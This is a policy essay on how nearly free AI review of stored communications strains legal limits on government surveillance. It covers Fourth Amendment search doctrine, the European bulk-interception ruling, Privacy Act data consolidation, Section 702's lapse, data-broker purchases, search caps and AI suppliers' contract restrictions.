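Suppose an agency lawfully holds a million messages from 20,000 people, 20 of whom are planning a fraud, and uses a language model to find them. If the model flags 95 per cent of those 20 and 0.5 per cent of everyone else, it flags 119 people, 19 of them correctly. The agency receives a quoted message from each person flagged and a short summary, from which it also learns that several hundred of the writers are in debt and that one group is organising a rent strike.

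| Rule | What counts as the search | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the database | A million messages from 20,000 people | Unlawful even with a warrant |
| Filter setting | Everything the answer reveals, by any route, about any of the 20,000 | Unclear until someone knows what "planning a fraud" means to the model |
| Output | The 119 quoted messages and the summary | A small search that a warrant might cover |
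| Inspection or use | The request and its results, but no earlier labelling | The agency must justify the request beforehand |

All these answers assume that the Fourth Amendment applies when an agency searches material it already holds, and courts disagree about that too. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit treated a search of stored Section 702 messages for an American's information as a separate event that must itself be reasonable. In 2024 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court held that such a search was not a separate event.

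Kerr's measure works well for a street address, because a judge can read the search term and know what counts as a match. "Planning a fraud" has no fixed meaning. It might cover a man boasting to friends, a novelist discussing a plot or someone who intends to pad an expense claim. Two models given the same words will flag different people, so a judge can approve the instruction without knowing whom it will flag.

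Searching by meaning also measures how closely a message matches, whereas a key either fits a lock or doesn't. According to the Texas Law Review note, the software first turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stores these lists in an index. It then does the same to the request and retrieves the messages whose numbers are most similar. Every stored message can therefore be scored on how closely it resembles talk of fraud, and an officer who wants more names can lower the score needed for a match.

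Kerr's argument depends on his description of a digital filter as "dumb". According to the Texas note, he exempts AI queries from his analysis because nobody can see how the model reaches its results. In his brief, he adds that a warrant for the contents of unknown people's accounts raises very different concerns from one for location data. So the measure that works best for geofences doesn't clearly show whether an AI's reading counts as a search.

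The summary is hard to count under the output measure. It is only a few lines long, but the model drew on the whole store to write it, so a court could count it as one item or as a search of 20,000 people. Kerr's concern with exposure handles this better, because the officer has plainly learned something about several hundred people in debt, even without their names. But a judge has to approve a warrant before the search, when nobody knows what the summary will reveal.

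The request also fails all of Bambauer's conditions. The agency has no known crime to start from, only 16 per cent of the people named are planning a fraud, and the rent strike is irrelevant. The agency could fix the last problem by limiting the model's output to yes or no for each message, but the other two would remain.

A request about a particular crime can be much easier to justify. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case from September 2025 in which investigators knew a suspect only by his online username. He had told an undercover investigator about two of his ChatGPT prompts, including one that asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that question. The search covered the contents of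 private conversations, but investigators already had a particular suspect and were looking for words that probably only he had written. As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have issued a binding decision on such a warrant.

### Bulk interception in Europe

In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about Britain's bulk interception of communications, the European Court of Human Rights held that such a programme interferes with privacy from the time an agency intercepts and stores messages. The interference becomes more serious when the agency applies search terms, and again when analysts read the results, and the need for safeguards increases with it. The court therefore does not have to pick one moment at which a search occurs. It found that Britain had violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister rather than an independent body authorised the interception,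 and partly because warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use.

Under this approach, the fraud search would interfere with the privacy of all 20,000 people, though only slightly for most of them. The agency would need independent approval before the model read anything, and stronger reasons before an analyst opened the 119 people's messages. Americans argue over what counts as a search because the Fourth Amendment gives no protection without one. The European approach avoids that cutoff, but it is less predictable because judges have to weigh whether each stage is necessary and proportionate. It also permits bulk interception in principle, so someone who objects to any reading of her messages could demand safeguards but could not stop the programme.

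## Which legal limits keep working when review is nearly free

American courts may take years to settle whether software conducts a search when it reads a message. Meanwhile, many other laws limit what agencies may obtain, keep and use. Cheap AI review will weaken the limits that protect people by making someone do work on each item, if a model can do that work instead.

Suppose an agency holds ten million messages and may keep one for more than five years only if somebody writes a short reason for keeping it. At five minutes per message and $40 an hour, writing all the reasons would cost about $33 million, so the agency would delete most of the messages. GPT-6 Luna could write them all for about $700, if each message takes 200 tokens to read and each reason takes 100 to write. A rule requiring the agency to delete every message after five years, with no exceptions, would work the same way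 whatever it cost to write reasons.

| Limit | Labour that protects people | Effect of cheap AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Files scattered across agencies | Finding, reading and linking the files | Most of the protection disappears |
| Written reasons, masked names, logged searches | Handling one message, name or search at a time | Weakens unless the rule changes |
| Warrants, deletion, purchase bans, storage on phones | Little, because the agency lacks the data | Mostly survives |
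| Purpose rules and caps on searches | Little | Survives if an outsider can check |
| Required human decisions | A person's attention to each case | Survives if the person has time to think |

### Files that were only hard to combine

The US tax agency, the Social Security Administration and the public health insurance programmes keep separate files on Americans. Combining those files used to take a lot of work, which protected people where the law was weak.

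The main law is the Privacy Act of 1974. It requires an agency to get a person's written consent before disclosing their record, even to the agency's own staff, but it has 13 exceptions. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), a report by Massachusetts Rep. Lori Trahan's office, argues that agencies have abused two of these exceptions.

One exception in the Privacy Act lets an agency show a record to any of its employees who need it to do their job. In 2025 the Trump administration relied on this exception to give Treasury records to staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose task was to improve software and computer systems across the government. Staff with a task that broad can claim to need almost any record.

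The other exception lets an agency share a record with outsiders for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Agencies write their own lists of routine uses. The Department of Transportation's list lets it send records to foreign governments for counter-terrorism purposes, including records from a system consumers use to report unsafe trucking companies.

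*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) describes how federal agencies have combined their files over the past two years. DOGE began the process, and other agencies then started sharing data with ICE. Schwartz and Trujillo, who write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, call the consolidation unlawful.

Even the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could not establish how much access DOGE had at the six agencies it examined or whether DOGE followed security rules, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. Two of the agencies disputed the GAO's authority to investigate. The position is worse still where expense was the only protection, because an agency that combines its files breaks no rule that a court could enforce.

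Scattered files also protected people who deserved no protection. Someone who claimed benefits under two names was safe as long as nobody compared the claims. A March 2025 executive order directed agencies to give the Treasury access to their records so that it could find fraud and improper payments, which is a reasonable aim. The high cost of comparing records hindered that search as much as it hindered compiling a file on every protester, so it probably left more offences undiscovered than a well-drafted rule would.

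### Procedures applied one item at a time

Minimisation rules limit what intelligence agencies may do with any Americans' messages they collect while monitoring foreigners. In a July 2026 analysis for Just Security, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explains how language models weaken the rules on retention, masking and searches.

Retention rules rest on the assumption that an agency will delete most information about Americans after five years. A senior official can extend the period by stating in writing that the information serves a foreign intelligence need. Few messages could qualify when analysts had to find the useful ones and explain why they mattered. A model can produce plausible reasons for keeping millions of messages. Reviewing ten million at ten seconds each would take the official about 14 years of full-time work, so he would have to approve them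 in batches, and his signature may become a formality. Patel adds that analysts may mark more material as potentially valuable, on the theory that a model could find connections a human reader would miss.

When an agency circulates a report that mentions an American, it normally masks the name by replacing it with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report, and that agency considers whether he needs it and records its decision. But a model can sometimes work out who a person is from the remaining details, as one did with anonymised interviews. If the report describes USP1 as a marine engineer who spoke at a certain conference in Lisbon, the analyst may get the name without asking the agency, and no record will show that he has it. The model may also name the wrong engineer, who then comes under suspicion.

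Search rules apply when an analyst types something that identifies an American, such as a name or an email address. The system logs each term, so an auditor can ask why the analyst used it. A search by meaning needs no such term, so it can return an American's messages without leaving that person's name in the log. A model working as an agent can also write and refine its own search terms.

Official counts of searches could become misleading if agents search by meaning instead of by name. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's searches for Americans' information in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. The fall is some evidence that such procedures restrain agents who search by name. But a question that names no American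 might not be counted, so the count could stay low while agents read more Americans' messages.

Outsiders have little chance of noticing a breach. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can reject an agency's procedures, but the people under surveillance do not know about its hearings. *Using the Current FISA Reauthorization Debate to Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) explains that the judges rely on the government's "heightened duty of candor", though they can appoint independent lawyers to help with novel questions. No court supervises collection under Executive Order 12333, which allows agencies to gather communications abroad in bulk. The FBI has no specific rules for searching that material for information about Americans.

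These procedures are worth repairing because they rarely stop a crime from being solved, since an investigator with a good reason can complete the paperwork and continue. An agency could require approval before a system shows an analyst information about an identifiable American, however the analyst phrased the question. It could also limit how many messages one official may exempt from deletion in a year. Patel wants Congress, at a minimum, to make agencies demonstrate that their retention, masking and search rules still work when analysts use language models.

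### Limits on what the state may obtain or keep

AI cannot review messages that an agency does not have, so a warrant requirement remains more effective than a rule about paperwork when review is nearly free. But part of its protection comes from the work of applying for a warrant. Software can draft applications, and judges often approve them within minutes, so police may apply for many more. They still need facts that connect the records to a crime, however well the application is written.

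People outside the police also know about a warrant. A judge sees the application, the company that holds the data receives the order, and a defendant can challenge it. A person the police never charge may not find out. A warrant requirement also prevents an investigator with only a hunch from searching, even when the hunch is right.

Inference can weaken limits on collection, because requiring a warrant for one kind of record protects people less when a model can work out much the same facts from other kinds.

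Deletion rules limit surveillance only if the data is deleted before it is analysed. Under its SOMALGET programme, the National Security Agency recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Analysts could probably have listened to only a small share of them in that time. If 300,000 people each talked for ten minutes a day, software could now transcribe every call for about $50,000 a day. The agency could then delete every recording on time and still keep a summary of each conversation.

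A deletion rule therefore has to cover summaries, labels and anything else that software has made from the data. Center for American Progress' *A 21st Century Privacy Act* proposes a similar rule for data that the government obtained unlawfully, and would require deleting systems built with it. Courts can order deletion, but an outsider can rarely confirm that no copy survives. Deletion can also make old cases harder to solve, since police who reopen a murder case after ten years cannot consult deleted messages.

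### Data for sale

Agencies can often buy records that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. They argue that the Supreme Court's ruling in *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to hand over records. Just Security cites a 2020 report that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

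The data that government agencies buy used to reveal less because analysts had to sort and match it. The rules on these purchases have not become stricter as that work has become cheaper. Under a 2024 policy, intelligence agencies should give extra protection to "sensitive" purchased data, but each agency decides which data qualifies and which safeguards to use.

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate did not take it up. The bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Congress has yet to pass, would also restrict such purchases. Patel supports the second bill as a remedy for many older problems, but thinks lawmakers must also address the use of language models on Americans' data.

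The government has a reasonable argument for buying data. Bang and Gallagher, writing for Bloomberg News, note that purchased data can provide valuable intelligence on foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals. Private companies can buy the same records, so a ban on government purchases would leave the police knowing less than an advertiser. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people or put them on a watchlist.

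Civilian agencies also use brokers to prevent fraud. In 2021 the Department of Labor gave the data company LexisNexis a $1.2 billion contract, later reduced to $528 million, to help stop fraudulent unemployment claims. Rep. Lori Trahan argues that agencies under deadline pressure turn to brokers partly because the Privacy Act makes it hard for them to get data from one another. She proposes having experts assess each commercial dataset before agencies use it and having the government publish the approvals, rather than banning the purchases.

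Her plan would probably let more fraud investigations continue than a ban would. A ban would be easier to enforce, because an auditor who finds a payment to a broker for prohibited data does not have to judge why the agency wanted it. But auditors would need to see every contract, including the Pentagon's undisclosed ones.

### Location records on the phone

Google went further than any of these rules in July 2025, when it moved Location History onto users' own devices. It told the Supreme Court that this put the data beyond the reach of geofence warrants. The limit holds even if police are dishonest, a judge is careless, or no official checks a log, because Google has no means of answering the request. Officers who already have a suspect can still seek a warrant to search his phone, but they can't start with a place and ask Google who was there.

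On-device storage may leave some robberies and murders unsolved. Nobody can say how many, because it is uncertain how often geofence warrants worked. It also blocks a request about a murder as well as one about a political rally, whereas a judge could approve the first and reject the second.

End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, has much the same effect. When a grand jury demanded records from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, the company could supply only the dates when the user created the account and last connected. Both protections depend on product design, so a company could remove them or a legislature could ban them.

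### Purposes and human decisions

The law can still restrict how an agency uses data it already has. A purpose rule might let officials search messages for terrorist plots but not for unpaid parking fines. Such a rule forbids the same searches when review is cheap, but breaking it becomes less expensive and more useful.

Officials can also interpret a permitted purpose more broadly. Just Security describes a 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism that calls for investigating non-governmental organisations and their funders under a law on foreign agents. The administration has also designated foreign groups as terrorist organisations, which gives it openings to investigate Americans with any connection to them. An agency that may search only for foreign intelligence can then search for information on many domestic critics.

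The executive can also abolish limits it wrote itself. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's rules on using AI in national security. The replacement rules require agencies to respect civil liberties without specifying how. A purpose limit in a statute is harder to remove, and a court can enforce it if someone with the right to sue learns of the breach.

Purpose rules require the state to ignore evidence of other offences. If the county with the rubble problem may read messages only to find dumped asbestos, it has to ignore an advert for an illegal garage sale, which is a small loss. A rule that made it ignore a plan to kill someone would be much harder to defend, so most legislatures would want an exception for serious violence.

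A law can also require a human to make certain decisions, such as whether to arrest someone or revoke a visa. The labour test needs care here because the limit depends on labour that the law does not allow a model to replace. In practice, the official may still do little more than sign. An official who must decide 480 cases in an eight-hour day has one minute for each and will usually accept the software's recommendation.

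The law could set a minimum time for each decision. If an official had to spend at least 20 minutes on a case, she could decide at most about 6,000 a year, however fast software prepared the files. An auditor can compare the number of decisions with the hours worked, which is easier than proving that the official failed to think. Requiring her to explain each decision in her own words would help less, since a model can write the explanation. The minimum would lengthen the queue, so some well-founded cases would wait or expire.

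### A fixed number of searches

Ordinary search rules require a justification for each search but don't limit the total number. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson have proposed search budgets, which would also cap the number of searches police may carry out. Police would then have to choose which searches to make, as they did when searches were expensive.

Suppose the county's inspectors may open 1,000 residents' files a year. Opening 300 files would find 30 builders who dumped asbestos, and opening 700 would find 350 people who held garage sales without a permit. Each load of asbestos does $5,000 of harm and each garage sale does $10, so the first search uncovers $500 of harm per file and the second uncovers $5. If a file costs a cent to read and there is no limit on how many they open, inspectors may as well do both searches. Under the 1,000-file limit, they would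 need a good reason to use more than two thirds of their files on garage sales.

As with measuring a search, the rule must specify whether a file counts toward the cap when software scans it or only when a person opens it. Separate caps for the two, with a much higher one for scans, would limit the intrusion at each stage.

A yearly cap on the number of files officials may search is easy to check if a court or another outside body keeps the count. However, it does not control whom officials choose. A cap of 1,000 files still lets them examine every journalist and opposition candidate in most cities, so it must be combined with a rule limiting the purposes of a search. A cap could also block an urgent search, for example if a child disappears after the police have used up the year's searches. An exception for emergencies would solve that, provided that someone other than the police decides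 what counts as an emergency.

In *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), law professor Paul Ohm and computer scientist Jonathan Frankle study systems that engineers made slow or wasteful on purpose. One is a stock exchange that sends trades through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them slightly and reduces the advantage of the fastest traders.

A government could build a similar delay into its records. Suppose a system took one minute to release each person's file and handled one request at a time. An investigator with 20 suspects would wait 20 minutes. Someone who wanted the files of 50 million people would wait 95 years. The delay would hardly affect ordinary detective work, but it would stop mass searches without requiring anybody to judge the searcher's motives.

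The delay would also stop a few mass searches that people might want, such as a search for a kidnapper among half a million drivers, which would take almost a year. The agency must not control the delay, because a department with its own copy of the files can search them at full speed. An independent records office, or the company that collected the data, would have to run the system and refuse to hand over the whole database.

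### Section 702 in December 2026

The largest American dispute over these limits concerns Section 702, which Congress let lapse on 12 June 2026. Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, as temporary head of the national intelligence office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

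Surveillance has continued despite the lapse, so what a model could read has not yet been reduced. The Brennan Center notes that the court supervising the programme approved it for another year on 17 March 2026, and approvals remain valid until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) adds that the court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing to hand over messages.

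If Congress does nothing before 17 March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. To get one, it will have to show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. At ten hours per application, preparing applications for all of the programme's nearly 350,000 targets would take about 1,750 people a full year. A model could do much of the writing, but that would not give the government probable cause for targets who are neither foreign powers nor their agents.

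The government might also fill the gap with an executive order. Two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration in June to draft one if necessary. Surveillance under an executive order could have less outside supervision than surveillance under Section 702. A lapse is therefore a less certain limit than a statute that forbids particular searches.

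By 18 November, congressional negotiators had not decided whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (4 December). Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, want to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes office. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) says the new Democratic majority would probably reform Section 702. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter from 27 groups opposing renewal through the defence bill.

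In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA warned that delay would put lives at risk at home and among troops abroad. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that the Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant for a search reasonably designed to acquire foreign intelligence.

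The 60 per cent figure is a good reason to keep collecting foreigners' messages but a much weaker reason to reject a warrant rule, which would apply only to searches for Americans. If each warrant took ten hours, warrants for the 7,413 searches the FBI reported in 2025 would occupy about 37 lawyers. The rule would do more harm by blocking searches for which the FBI has no probable cause, such as a check on whether foreign hackers are targeting an American company. Allowing searches with the company's consent would avoid much of that harm.

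The wording of a warrant rule matters more now that analysts can use language models. The Congressional Research Service describes one option, requiring a warrant to search the data "using U.S. person terms", and notes that a Senate bill, S. 3893, would introduce a warrant requirement. If the rule applies only when someone types an American's name or address, an analyst can avoid it by asking a model about a topic instead. Congress could prevent this by requiring a warrant before anyone sees an American's private messages, whatever the search terms were.

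### Rewriting the Privacy Act

Members of Congress also want to restore some of the separation between government files. In a February 2026 report, Rep. Lori Trahan proposed abolishing the "need-to-know" and "routine use" exceptions and requiring each use of personal data to serve a purpose that Congress has authorised, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She argues that the present law makes harmless sharing needlessly difficult while dangerous uses escape scrutiny.

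Her most useful proposal may be a new investigative body in the legislative branch that could see activity data from agencies' computer systems and inspect high-risk uses directly. The Government Accountability Office had to ask agencies for their records and depend on their cooperation. She would also let courts stop unlawful sharing, recognise privacy harms that cost the victim no money, and increase criminal penalties. The executive branch would still decide whether to prosecute its own officials, so private lawsuits would matter a great deal.

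*Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (3 December 2026) announced a narrower measure, the Federal Data Stewardship Act. It would let people seek court orders against continued data sharing and make agencies report to Congress again. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, also calls for wider coverage and independent oversight.

None of these proposals is law. Trahan's report focuses on civilian agencies, and the existing act has many exemptions for law enforcement and immigration. A reform that kept those exemptions would give the least protection to people whose files are read by officials who can also detain them.

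### When a supplier refuses

A company can refuse to let the state use its model for certain kinds of monitoring. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its language model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reports that the Pentagon wanted to replace those restrictions with permission for "any lawful use" and, when Anthropic refused, moved to exclude it from defence contracts.

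The dispute was partly about purchased data. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a New York Times report that the government specifically wanted to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that no further restriction was needed because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. The government's side also has a democratic argument, that a company able to veto lawful uses is making public policy, and voters can't remove it as they can a government. But the Pentagon does not count its purchases of Americans' data as mass surveillance, so its promise to obey the law would still allow the disputed use.

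Courts have reached different results, under different laws, on the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier and do not address what the government may read.

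A supplier can enforce its terms only if it knows how the customer is using the model, which is hard to know on a classified network. The terms may also leave out the agencies that matter most. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* notes that OpenAI excluded the National Security Agency from the scope of its contract. If a supplier does succeed in refusing a use, it could hinder good investigations as well as abusive ones, and the people who make that choice are unelected.

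The Pentagon still had models to use after one company refused, because by May 2026 it had agreements with eight others, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Even if every leading developer refused, the government could run models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind.

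A joint refusal would therefore delay the hardest analysis by perhaps three to six months. It would hardly delay bulk sorting, which much cheaper models can already do. The developer of a downloadable model can forbid surveillance in its licence, but cannot see who runs the model or switch it off. Congress could make Anthropic's restriction last by applying it to the agencies, whichever model they use.
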